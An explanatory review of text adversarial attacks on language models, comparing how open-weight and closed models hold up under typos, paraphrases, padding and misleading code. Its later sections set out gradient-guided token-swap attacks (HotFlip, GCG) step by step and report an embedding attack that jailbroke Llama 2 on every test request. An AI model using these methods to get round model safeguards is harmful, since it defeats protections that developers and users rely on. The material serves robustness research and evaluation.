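# Text adversarial examples against large language models, and how open and closed models compare

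## What a text adversarial example is, and what open and closed models are

A text adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a language model gets it wrong, although a human reader would still give the original answer. The alteration is called a perturbation, and it can be as small as one mistyped letter. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people now use them to answer questions, write software and assess documents. Some LLMs are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") and run the model on their own machines, as with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Others, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, are closed, and users can reach them only through the provider's interface. A single test can't settle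 whether closed models withstand altered text better than open-weight ones, mostly because the two kinds of model don't permit the same experiments.

Adversarial examples are older than LLMs. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critical review of the field, trace them to a 2004 demonstration of junk mail getting past a spam filter. The term comes from work on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a change too faint for people to notice could make an image classifier name the wrong object, and that an image made to fool one network often fooled another. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that simple linear classifiers have the same problem. Work on text followed. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting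 sentence to Wikipedia paragraphs, and the average score of sixteen question-answering models fell from 75% to 36%. Attacks on sentiment classifiers, which sort reviews into positive and negative, multiplied over the next few years, and Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked how many of them were legitimate. By 2023, researchers were targeting LLMs. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, attacked 4,788 prompts for models that included ChatGPT and GPT-4. The problem persists in larger models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by roughly 2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

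### The definition

Let F be a model, x an input with correct answer y, and x′ an altered version of x. x′ is an adversarial example if F(x) = y, x′ belongs to a permitted set of alterations of x, y is still the correct answer to x′, and F(x′) ≠ y. Morris and colleagues define it similarly, using a yes-or-no goal function G, which records whether the attack met its goal, and yes-or-no constraints C₁ … Cₙ that the alteration has to satisfy. The goal may be any wrong answer ("untargeted") or one particular wrong answer ("targeted").

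Requiring F(x) = y prevents a tester from counting the model's ignorance as fragility. The answer y must also stay correct after the text is changed, because otherwise the tester may have asked a new question. The permitted set limits how much the attacker may change, so a success rate means little without knowing what the set contained.

To find x′, the attacker searches the permitted set C for the perturbation δ that maximises the loss L[F(x + δ); y], in the notation of Zhu and colleagues. The loss grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. An attacker who has the model's weights can use gradients to guide the search, while one who doesn't has to query the model repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues altered the instruction instead of the individual question, searching for a single altered instruction that would worsen the model's answers across a whole dataset.

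Searching for alterations that fool a model is far more effective than adding random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half correctly. When a search altered the digits far less, the network targeted by the search got none right. Research on LLMs often doesn't separate searched alterations from unsearched ones. Zhu and colleagues call both ordinary typos and strategic alterations adversarial, which they admit is a "slight abuse of terminology". Romanou and colleagues apply typos, spacing changes and rewordings without searching for the ones that most affect a particular model. Results from unsearched changes are better read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could do.

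### What counts as a small change

An image is a list of pixel values, so a "small" change to it can be defined as a small distance. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r with the smallest length ‖r‖₂ such that the classifier assigns x + r a chosen wrong label and x + r is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Later researchers often set a limit in advance, such as changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. The vision literature still uses numerical distance. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes its subject as inputs x and x̃ for which ‖x − x̃‖ is very small.

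Text has no natural measure of how small a change is, as images do. A language model reads tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and nothing lies halfway between "film" and "films". An edit to text also can't be invisible in the way a pixel change can, because two different sequences of text, as Morris and colleagues put it, are "never entirely indistinguishable". Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a small change, and they have tried counting edits, computing similarity of meaning, and asking people.

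Counting edits is easy but crude, because changing one word can turn a summer's day into a winter's day. The usual automatic check on meaning converts both sentences into vectors and requires the angle between them to be small, but it misses many changes in meaning. TextFooler, a well-known attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms, turned a reviewer's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier changed its verdict from positive to negative, as most readers would. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether such edits preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of another attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker, its success rate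 dropped from over 80% to under 20%, which shows that most of the apparent vulnerability came from a loose definition of an adversarial example.

Romanou and colleagues accept an alteration if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed for it disappears. For comparing models, this seems a better standard than preserving meaning, since the answer is what gets scored. Changing "why" to "wherefore", for example, keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English. By their count, 99.8% of the cases they checked kept all the crucial information, though another LLM did most of the judging, and three human experts labelled a sample of the riskier edits. Jia and Liang had already required something similar, that a human would still judge the stated answer correct.

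### Characters, words and sentences

Researchers usually sort perturbations by the size of the unit they change. One character-level perturbation in Zhu and colleagues' experiments changed "Determine" to "Qetermine" in the instruction. The text to classify contained the word "awful", which should have been enough to classify it correctly, but the model's attention, as the researchers measured it, shifted to the misspelling and the model answered wrongly.

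In a word-level example from Morris and colleagues, a classifier correctly labeled the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but changing "film" to "films" made it label the review as positive.

At the sentence level, Jia and Liang gave a model a paragraph about American football and asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The model correctly answered John Elway. When they appended "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, the model answered Jeff Dean. Rewording a whole request is also a sentence-level change. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) gives the pair "Generate SQL query for selecting records" and "Craft a database query to fetch entries", which share an intent but can produce quite different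 code. Formatting changes can also cause problems. Romanou and colleagues pad prompts with spaces, quotation marks and blank lines.

The football example shows a different fault from the other two. A model that fails on "films" is oversensitive, because it reacts to a difference that doesn't matter. A model that accepts Jeff Dean is what Jia and Liang call overly stable, because it doesn't distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. Fixing one fault doesn't necessarily fix the other.

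Studies label the levels differently, so claims about which level does the most harm need some care. Zhu and colleagues found that word swaps reduced models' performance by about a third on average, and typos by about a fifth. Liu and colleagues also found that word-level changes were a serious problem for code models, and that sentence-level changes were the mildest. But Romanou and colleagues count typos and stray spaces as word-level changes, while most others classify them as character-level.

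### Wrong answers, jailbreaks and injected instructions

All the examples so far are meant to make a model answer an ordinary question wrongly. A jailbreak is meant to make it produce output that its developer has disallowed. A prompt injection is text planted in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page, to redirect the model from the user's task to the attacker's. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy, accordingly lists direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection under separate headings.

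This distinction matters for measurement, because a jailbreak rate can't be compared directly with accuracy on altered exam questions. An attacker who alters an ordinary question has to preserve its meaning, since otherwise the correct answer may change too, and this is why x′ is limited. A jailbreak has no such meaning to preserve, because the output it seeks is disallowed whatever the input, and Rando and colleagues argue that no meaningful bound on the attack exists. Jailbreak success is also harder to recognise. Early studies searched the reply for set phrases, and later ones mostly ask another LLM whether the reply is harmful, though such judges make mistakes and can be attacked themselves. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that a generative model has a distribution of possible replies to any prompt, so a single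 reply may be weak evidence of whether an attack works.

Some tasks have no single correct answer, so researchers have to choose what counts as a successful attack. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited scientific papers to raise the scores that LLM reviewers gave them. They counted an attack as successful if the total score rose by at least 1.0. A different threshold would have given a different success rate from the same experiment.

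### Keeping score

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, but only 72 after someone alters the wording. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 72%. Its performance drop rate is the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, or (90 − 72) / 90 = 20%. Zhu and colleagues introduced this measure because clean accuracy differs so much between models and tasks. The rate is negative when the alteration improves accuracy.

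The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended failure. If the attacker works on the 90 correct answers and makes 18 of them wrong, the attack success rate is 20%, the same as the drop rate. The two rates differ when an edit also corrects some answers that were wrong. If 22 correct answers become wrong and 4 wrong answers become correct, the model still scores 72 and the drop rate is still 20%, but the attack succeeded on 22 of 90, or 24%.

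Results also depend on whether a study reports an average or a worst case. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and two kinds of edit each break 18 of those answers, with no overlap. Robust accuracy is 72% under either edit, but an attacker who can choose the more harmful edit for each question leaves only 54 correct. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness by the worst case, as one minus the highest risk that any permitted attack achieves. Human accuracy also falls under worst-case scoring. When Jia and Liang kept the most damaging of up to five altered versions per question, it dropped from 92.6% to 79.5%, compared with 89.2% for one randomly chosen distractor. They attributed much of the larger drop to ordinary slips, which become more likely with every extra try.

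The drop rate has a trap of its own, which a few invented figures make plain.

| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, altered | Performance drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90 of 100 | 72 of 100 | 20% |
| Weak | 40 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 10% |
| Guessing among four options | 25 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0% |

The weak model guesses, yet its lower drop rate makes it look twice as robust as the strong one, even though it gives half as many right answers on altered text. Something like this can happen in practice. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Flan-T5-large, an open-weight model with only 0.8 billion parameters, had an average drop rate of 13%, compared with 18% for ChatGPT, although they had excluded models that did badly on clean prompts. GPT-4's drop rate was only 8%, but attacking it directly was too expensive, so they reused prompts made against ChatGPT. The low figure may be partly because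 those prompts transferred poorly.

Romanou and colleagues measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right and gets the other 20 right under half of their wordings. Its average accuracy is 90%, and the total variance of its right-or-wrong results is 0.09. Changes of wording in the 20 unstable questions contribute 0.05 of that, and differences in difficulty between questions contribute the other 0.04. The brittleness score is the share due to wording, here 56%. In their experiments, wording accounted for up to half of a model's variance. They ran each test once, so that share also includes any randomness in the model's replies.

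### Access, and the difference between a model and a system

White-box access means having the model's weights and gradients. Grey-box access gives partial signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and black-box access gives only the output. Papers use these terms loosely. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) counts attacks that read confidence scores as black-box. Yet it calls its own experiments white-box because the models ran locally, although the probabilities of the four answer options guided the search.

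Jia and Liang's study gives a rough idea of how much access to a model helps an attacker. The four models averaged 75.7% without an attack. Adding a randomly chosen distracting sentence, which required no access, lowered the average to about 43%. Trying several sentences and keeping the one that lowered the score most required only the models' answers and brought the average to 31.3%. A search that used the models' probabilities and many more queries brought it to 6.7%, but that attack could also add gibberish, so access wasn't the only difference.

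An open-weight model allows all of this, including access to gradients, whereas the provider of a closed model decides what the tester sees. Many papers call downloadable models "open-source", but developers often withhold the training data and code, and the licences vary. Of the models Dubrovsky and colleagues used, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B are under the permissive Apache licence, and Llama-3.1-8B is under Meta's own terms.

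A second asymmetry is that a closed product is a whole system, which may include hidden instructions from the provider and filters on inputs and outputs as well as the model. Rando and colleagues complain that researchers end up analysing this whole system, and that providers update it without notice, so outsiders can't be sure which version a result describes. Testers usually run a downloaded model without these additions. Romanou and colleagues, for example, ran Llama and Qwen on their own cluster but tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as commercial services. Settings also differ. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and say that its results therefore understate what it can do.

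When a closed product resists an attack, the reason may be the model itself or something added around it, such as a filter. A filter could account for most of the resistance to jailbreaks. It probably helps little with misspelled exam questions, since they contain nothing harmful for it to detect. The robustness gap, meaning the difference in how much the same effort by an attacker harms open-weight and closed models, can therefore refer to the networks themselves or to the products people use. A closed product could be more robust than an open one even if its underlying model is no more robust than an open-weight model.

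## Side-by-side tests of open and closed models

The simplest way to look for a robustness gap is to alter a set of questions, give them to open-weight and closed models, and compare how far each model's score drops. This works on closed models because the tester needs only their answers. Interpreting the results is harder, because the open models in these tests also tend to be smaller and less capable than the closed ones, and either difference could cause a gap on its own.

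Shared test sets of this kind are older than ChatGPT. *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE, 2021) applied fourteen attacks to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and used crowd workers to check the altered examples. The language models of the time did poorly on it. The set is fixed, so anyone can rerun it on a newer model. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) ran it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and added harder examples, made against open-weight models, that still fooled both GPT models. *PromptRobust* (Zhu and colleagues, 2023) covered both open and closed models but did not test them all equally, since it tested GPT-4 only on prompts made against ChatGPT.

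### How Brittlebench works

Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, is the most detailed of the recent comparisons. It applies fifteen alterations, in four groups:

- Word-level changes: typos, deleted function words such as "of", extra spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, merged words and split words.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or blank lines at each end of the prompt.
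- Added context: a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal, or an explanatory restatement of the question.
- Paraphrases by GPT-4o, which changed the vocabulary, the syntax, or whatever it liked.

The questions come from six multiple-choice exams: MMLU, ARC (school-level science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems) and LogiQA (logic). The closed models are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The open-weight models are three Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and two with 70 billion, and three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion. Most of the researchers work at Meta, which makes Llama.

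GPT-5 checked whether the questions still had the same answers in 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word-level changes. It found five failures, hence the 99.8% figure. In those cases, the edit changed wording essential to the question's logic, for example by splitting "greater than". The typo setting is fairly heavy, with each word having a 50% chance of being altered, and GPT-5 may read garbled text more easily than most people do. However, it agreed with the three human experts 94% of the time on a smaller sample that they labelled.

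Romanou and colleagues then split the variance of each model's results. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question, and P the wording. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term is the variance between the questions' average results, which reflects difficulty, and the second is the average variance between wordings of the same question. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total, after summing each term over the six exams. It is about half for most of the open-weight models and lower for the closed models, though still more than a quarter.

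This apparent robustness gap may partly reflect guessing, which also raises the brittleness score. A model that guessed afresh at each of a question's sixteen wordings (the original plus fifteen alterations) would have a brittleness score of about 94%. The brittleness score therefore understates weak models' robustness, while the performance drop rate overstates it. Neither measure separates robustness from skill when models differ in both.

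### How large is the gap?

The drop in accuracy is easier to interpret, but it can be averaged in more than one way. The table gives two averages, both calculated from the results for prompts without worked examples. The first is the average drop from the most harmful alteration in each of the four groups. The second is the average drop across all fifteen alterations.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop, worst alteration per group (points) | Drop, all fifteen alterations (points) |
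|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 78.6 | 2.58 | 1.48 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 74.0 | 5.13 | 4.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 3.57 | 1.97 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 4.23 | 2.59 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 5.72 | 3.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 6.63 | 2.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 4.60 | 2.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 11.45 | 4.73 |

On the first average, the closed models lose about 3.9 points and the open ones about 6.0. Counting only the three largest open models lowers the open average to about 4.5, which removes most of the gap. On the second average, the losses are close, at 2.8 points for the closed models, 2.9 for all the open ones and 2.5 for the three largest. It would be hard to defend any one of these comparisons as the robustness gap between open and closed models.

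Two closed models are also a small sample. They differ by about 2.6 points on the first average, more than the 2.2 points between the closed and open means. Claude Opus 4.5 has the smallest drop of the eight models on both averages, while GPT-5 has a larger drop on the second than every open model except the smallest Llama. Romanou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the six exams. For the worst word-level change, the 95% interval runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5, from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5 and from 3.2 to 15.6 for Qwen3-32B. These intervals overlap too much to rank the three models.

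Nearly all of the gap on the first average comes from padding. The most harmful padding lowers Claude Opus 4.5's score by 1.9 points and GPT-5's by 0.8, but it lowers the open models' scores by 5.4 to 21.6. The worst word-level change affects both groups similarly, lowering the closed models' scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points and the open models' by 7.1 to 9.4. Without the padding group, the closed models lose more on average than the open ones, 4.7 points against 4.3. Stray quotation marks are a real nuisance for anyone who runs a small open model, but they are weak evidence that closed models understand altered text better, particularly since an outsider can't see what a provider does to a prompt before it reaches the model.

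The scoring method may matter as much as the models. The study contains an earlier and a later set of results for the open-weight models, and the two differ widely. Qwen3-32B's clean accuracy is 54.8% in one and 81.5% in the other, while the closed models' clean scores are identical in both. The gap probably comes from a change in how the open models' answers were obtained. Romanou and colleagues describe one method that compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, and another that lets the model write out its reasoning, up to 32,768 tokens, before choosing. They asked the closed models for the letter alone. If the later results do come from the second method, the open models could write out their reasoning before answering, unlike the closed ones. In the earlier results, the closed models did slightly worse, losing about 2.8 points on average over all the alterations,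 compared with about 2.1 for the open models.

### Does reasoning help?

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and more reasoning might have protected it better. Romanou and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning on Claude Opus 4.5, using typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Without step-by-step reasoning, these alterations lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With it, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points. Reasoning therefore made the model more accurate on both original and altered text, but reduced the drop by only about a seventh. The alterations also made the reasoning slightly worse, according to GPT-5's grades for coherence and completeness.

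A smaller test of GPT-4o supports the same conclusion. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that step-by-step prompting raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 42% to 90%. Typos that swapped letters then lowered it to 70%. The test used only 100 problems, but a 20-point drop is too large to attribute to chance. On three other benchmarks, step-by-step prompting gave no consistent advantage.

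Both results are weak evidence about GPT-5 with its full reasoning switched on, but they suggest that more reasoning would mainly have raised its clean score and left much of its sensitivity to wording in place.

### Synonyms

A comparison that included more closed models found almost no gap between open and closed models. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested six closed and seventeen open-weight models on questions in which Llama-3.3-70B had replaced words with synonyms. They used MMLU, SQuAD (a set of reading-comprehension questions) and AMEGA (a set of clinical cases that the model answers in its own words and another LLM marks out of 50). The table groups their results by model size. The "larger" open models are the eight with at least 20 billion parameters.

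| Average drop after synonym swaps | Six closed models | Eight larger open models | Nine smaller open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (points) | 8.8 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| SQuAD, exact match (points) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| AMEGA (marks out of 50) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The half-point difference between the drops on MMLU nearly disappears when each drop is divided by clean accuracy, which gives 11.9% for the closed models and 11.6% for the larger open ones. The smaller open models appear more robust on MMLU mostly because some of them had low accuracy to begin with. Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, got 25.7% of the original questions right, about what guessing among four options would achieve, and lost only 0.9 points.

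The study tested both closed and open-weight models from OpenAI, so two models from the same developer can be compared. The closed GPT-5-mini lost 9.3 points from a clean score of 80.0%, a relative drop of 11.6%. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7 points from 86.1%, a relative drop of 11.3%. On this evidence, publishing the weights makes no visible difference to how well a model handles synonyms. However, the six closed models are all cheaper versions with names like "nano", "mini" and "flash", so the study doesn't show whether the most expensive closed models do better.

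Some of the synonyms are also questionable. In one item about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the name of his theory, so a student who knew the theory might hesitate over the replacement. Kostić and colleagues had told Llama to leave specialist terms alone, but it evidently didn't always do so. Some of the drop in scores may therefore reflect information lost in the rewording. This weakens the absolute figures more than the comparison between models, since every model answered the same reworded questions. Changes to sentence structure, which kept the original words, lowered the models' MMLU scores by only 1.6 points on average.

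The synonym results also differ sharply from Brittlebench's. Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU in the synonym study, but only 0.8 points across Brittlebench's six exams when GPT-4o changed the vocabulary. The exams and the rewriting models differed, and Kostić and colleagues reworded the answer options as well as the questions. *perturber* (2026), which describes a software tool from IBM, attributes this kind of disagreement to researchers each writing their own version of the same alteration, and offers 68 reusable standard ones. Until studies use the same alterations, any gap between a closed model's drop in one paper and an open model's drop in another will mostly reflect differences in the papers' methods.

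### Misleading code

The results for code look different at first. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code*, Hossen and Hei (2025) added up to three lines of irrelevant or misleading code and comments to the end of Python problems from two standard sets, HumanEval and MBPP, then ran each model's solutions against unit tests. They report that the open models lost between 12% and 34% of their correct solutions and the closed models between 3% and 24%, and conclude that commercial models are more resilient.

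They either picked the extra lines at random from a short handwritten list, such as an unused variable or an irrelevant comment, or asked GPT-4 Turbo to write lines that would mislead an AI coding assistant working on that particular problem. They call the second method DegradePrompter. The performance drop rates below are averages from their results for five open and three closed models.

| | HumanEval, handwritten | HumanEval, DegradePrompter | MBPP, handwritten | MBPP, DegradePrompter |
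|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 24% | 25% | 13% | 21% |
| Three closed models | 4% | 17% | 2% | 18% |

The gap between open and closed models shrank when the distracting lines fit the problem, from 19 percentage points to 8 on HumanEval and from 10 to 3 on MBPP. Cruder distractions made the closed models look more robust than they were, because they rarely affected those models but caused some of the weaker open ones to fail. OctoCoder (15B parameters), for example, lost more than half its correct HumanEval solutions. Better distractions hurt both groups.

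The remaining gap on HumanEval is largely due to GPT-4o, which lost only 2.7%. The other two closed models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, lost 23.9% and 24.9%, about as much as the average open model. DeepSeek-Coder, an open-weight model with 6.7 billion parameters, lost 15.7%. A larger version with 33 billion parameters lost 12.7% on HumanEval and 13.4% on MBPP, the latter slightly less than GPT-4o's 13.9%.

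Hossen and Hei used the same procedure to produce the misleading lines for all eight models, open and closed, and didn't tailor them to any one model. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how vulnerable each model would be to an attack designed for it, and they say that attacks with access to a model's internals could give a more accurate picture. They attribute the closed models' resilience to "advanced resilience techniques" in development, but they didn't test that explanation, and the results for Claude and Gemini don't fit it well.

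The altered problems may also no longer have had the same answers. Hossen and Hei limited the change by measuring the similarity of sentence vectors, an automatic check that can miss a change of meaning. A misleading comment at the end of a problem could look like part of the specification, and a model that followed it would fail the unit tests despite following the apparent instructions.

### Openness, size and skill

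Comparing open and closed models of the same size would address these confounds, but nobody outside the companies can do this because the developers don't publish the sizes of their closed models. Hossen and Hei list the sizes of all three closed models as "unknown".

It isn't clear that open and closed models should be matched by size. In Brittlebench, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters cut Llama 3.1's average drop over all fifteen alterations from 4.7 points to 3.1, but going from 4 to 8 billion didn't help Qwen3. In the tests with synonyms, larger models weren't consistently more robust. *LANTERN* (2026), which altered instructions for open-ended writing and other tasks, notes that Phi-4, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, did poorly despite its size. It also found that instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests, handled the alterations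 better than their base models. Closed chatbots have had such training, so a test comparing them with open base models would partly measure the benefit of instruction tuning.

Clean accuracy is more practical to match, since every study reports it. In Brittlebench, the three Qwen3 models score between 75.7% and 81.5% on unaltered questions, close to the closed models' 74.0% and 78.6%. Under the worst alteration in each group, the Qwen3 models lose 4.9 points on average and the closed models lose 3.9. Over all fifteen alterations, the Qwen3 models lose less, at 2.3 points compared with 2.8. In the code study, the two open models with clean HumanEval scores above 70% lost 16% and 17% to DegradePrompter, while the three with lower scores lost 25% to 34%. Some of the larger losses seen in open models are probably due to the models being weaker, rather than to their being open.

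Matching models on clean accuracy can mislead, because a model may have seen the original exam questions in training. It could then score well on the familiar wording and lose points when the questions are reworded. The drop would look like fragility even though it came from an inflated clean score. Developers of both open and closed models often keep their training data private, so a tester usually can't tell which models this affects.

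### What an average leaves out

Two models with the same average drop in accuracy can differ in how vulnerable they are to an attacker. Suppose each model answers 100 original questions correctly, then gets five of them wrong under each of fifteen alterations. If the first model fails on the same five questions every time and the second fails on a different five each time, an attacker who can choose the best alteration for each question gets five wrong answers from the first model and 75 from the second.

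The variance split does distinguish these two models, with brittleness scores of about 7% and 98%. This is a reason to give some weight to the closed models' lower scores in Brittlebench, despite the problem with guessing. Their answers may flip less often even where their average losses are no smaller. A single alteration changed the order of the models in 63% of cases, but Romanou and colleagues calculated this only for the six open models, so it can't be used to compare open and closed models.

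A worst case over fifteen alterations covers only those fifteen, each applied alone. When Romanou and colleagues applied two in succession to Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MMLU fell by up to about 45%, far more than under any single one. Changing the task had an even larger effect. On HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%, mostly because the models copied the misspellings into their programs, which then wouldn't run. Romanou and colleagues didn't run the closed models on either test, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 would have copied the misspellings too.

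None of these comparisons searched for the alteration that would harm a given model's performance most. They are good evidence of how models handle careless typing and reworded questions, on which the larger open models and the closed ones perform similarly. They don't test how a model holds up against an attacker who adapts to it, and who can use the weights to design the attack if the model is open-weight.

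## Experiments that use a model's weights

Tests that use a model's weights to guide the search for harmful edits to its input text come closest to showing how badly the model can fail. They also help explain the failures, because the tester can read the model's internal states. Outsiders can run these tests only on open-weight models, so they have no comparable results for closed ones.

### Using gradients to choose an edit

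The standard technique is HotFlip. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used it against a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the centenary of Soweto changed the classifier's label from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95%.

Before a language model does anything else, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient of the loss at that embedding shows how the loss would change if each number rose slightly. In its modern form, the attack works like this:

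1. Run the model on the text and compute the loss (a forward pass).
2. Work back through the network to find the gradient g at each token's embedding (a backward pass).
3. For every position and every possible replacement, estimate how much the loss would change if token b replaced token a. The estimate is (e_b − e_a)·g, where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings.
4. Keep the swaps with the highest scores, run the model on each altered text, and choose the one that raises the loss most.
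5. Start again from the altered text, until the answer changes or the attacker has used up the permitted edits.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with g = (0.5, −1.0) and e_a = (1, 0). Replacing a with a token at (0.2, −0.8) moves the embedding by (−0.8, −0.8), so the score is −0.8 × 0.5 + (−0.8) × (−1.0) = 0.4. A token at (1.5, 0.4) moves it by (0.5, 0.4) and scores 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15. The attacker would keep the first candidate, which should raise the loss, and drop the second, which should lower it.

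Ebrahimi and colleagues derived the score in a slightly different form. They represented each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the alphabet. Replacing a with b moves the 1 from a's place to b's, so the estimated change in the loss J is ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a. Multiplying such a row by the table of embeddings gives the character's embedding, so ∂J/∂x_b equals e_b·g and the two forms agree. The embedding form is still in use. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it for a different purpose, to spoil a model's written reasoning for anyone who trains a copy of the model on it.

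The estimate is fast. A text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about five million single swaps, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to score them all. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose between sequences of edits by adding up these scores. Later methods added step 4, the check with real forward passes. One of these is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), published in 2023 as a way to jailbreak chatbots.

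The search fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong answers with at least 90% confidence. With the threshold at 50%, the search changed 4.18% of the characters on average. An attack that tried random character changes did much worse. People could still read the altered stories, and their median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

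Fooling a classifier by swapping whole words was much harder. In a test on film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace function words. Under those rules, they found adversarial examples with one or two swaps for only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had got right. The gradient doesn't help much if few of the permitted edits mislead the classifier.

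### Why the estimate is often wrong

A gradient describes how the loss changes when an embedding moves a tiny distance, but replacing a token moves it all the way to another token's embedding. In the worked example, the better candidate is about 1.13 away from the original embedding, which has length 1. Over that distance the loss could rise by far more than 0.4, or fall. *GlitchMiner* (2024) attributes the errors of these methods to this problem, and notes that GCG compensates by testing a large batch of candidates. The gradient at one position also depends on the rest of the text, so the attacker has to recompute it after each swap.

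The size of the error seems to depend on the task. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compared the estimated and true rankings of swaps in attacks on document retrieval systems. The gradient ranked the best swap first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. That is far better than chance, given the size of a typical vocabulary, but too unreliable for an attacker to simply use the top-ranked swap.

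*ADAPT* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a search for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the gradient's top 1,024 candidates, so a candidate's rank within that list barely predicted whether it would help. The gradient may still have been useful for choosing those 1,024 candidates.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the checking in step 4 adds. They attacked GPT-2, a small open-weight model from 2019, by replacing up to 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages. The loss on the original passages averaged 3.9. Using only the gradient's top-ranked token at each position raised it to 8.9, barely more than the 8.6 that random tokens produced. Checking the top 100 candidates raised it to 11.7. The comparison with random tokens may slightly understate how much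 the gradient helps, because the attack kept a swap only if it increased the loss, and with one candidate per position it may have made fewer swaps. Even so, most of the attack's advantage over random tokens came from the checking.

### Attacks on the embeddings themselves

An attacker who runs the model can avoid the problem of distance by not using tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, fed altered embeddings straight into the network. They could move all the embeddings at once, in steps as small as they liked, instead of changing one token at a time. They tried to jailbreak the model and counted an attempt as successful if it began the compliant reply they wanted. Against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the attack succeeded on every request in a standard set and needed an average of 8.8 forward and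 backward passes. They describe this as orders of magnitude faster than the token searches of the time.

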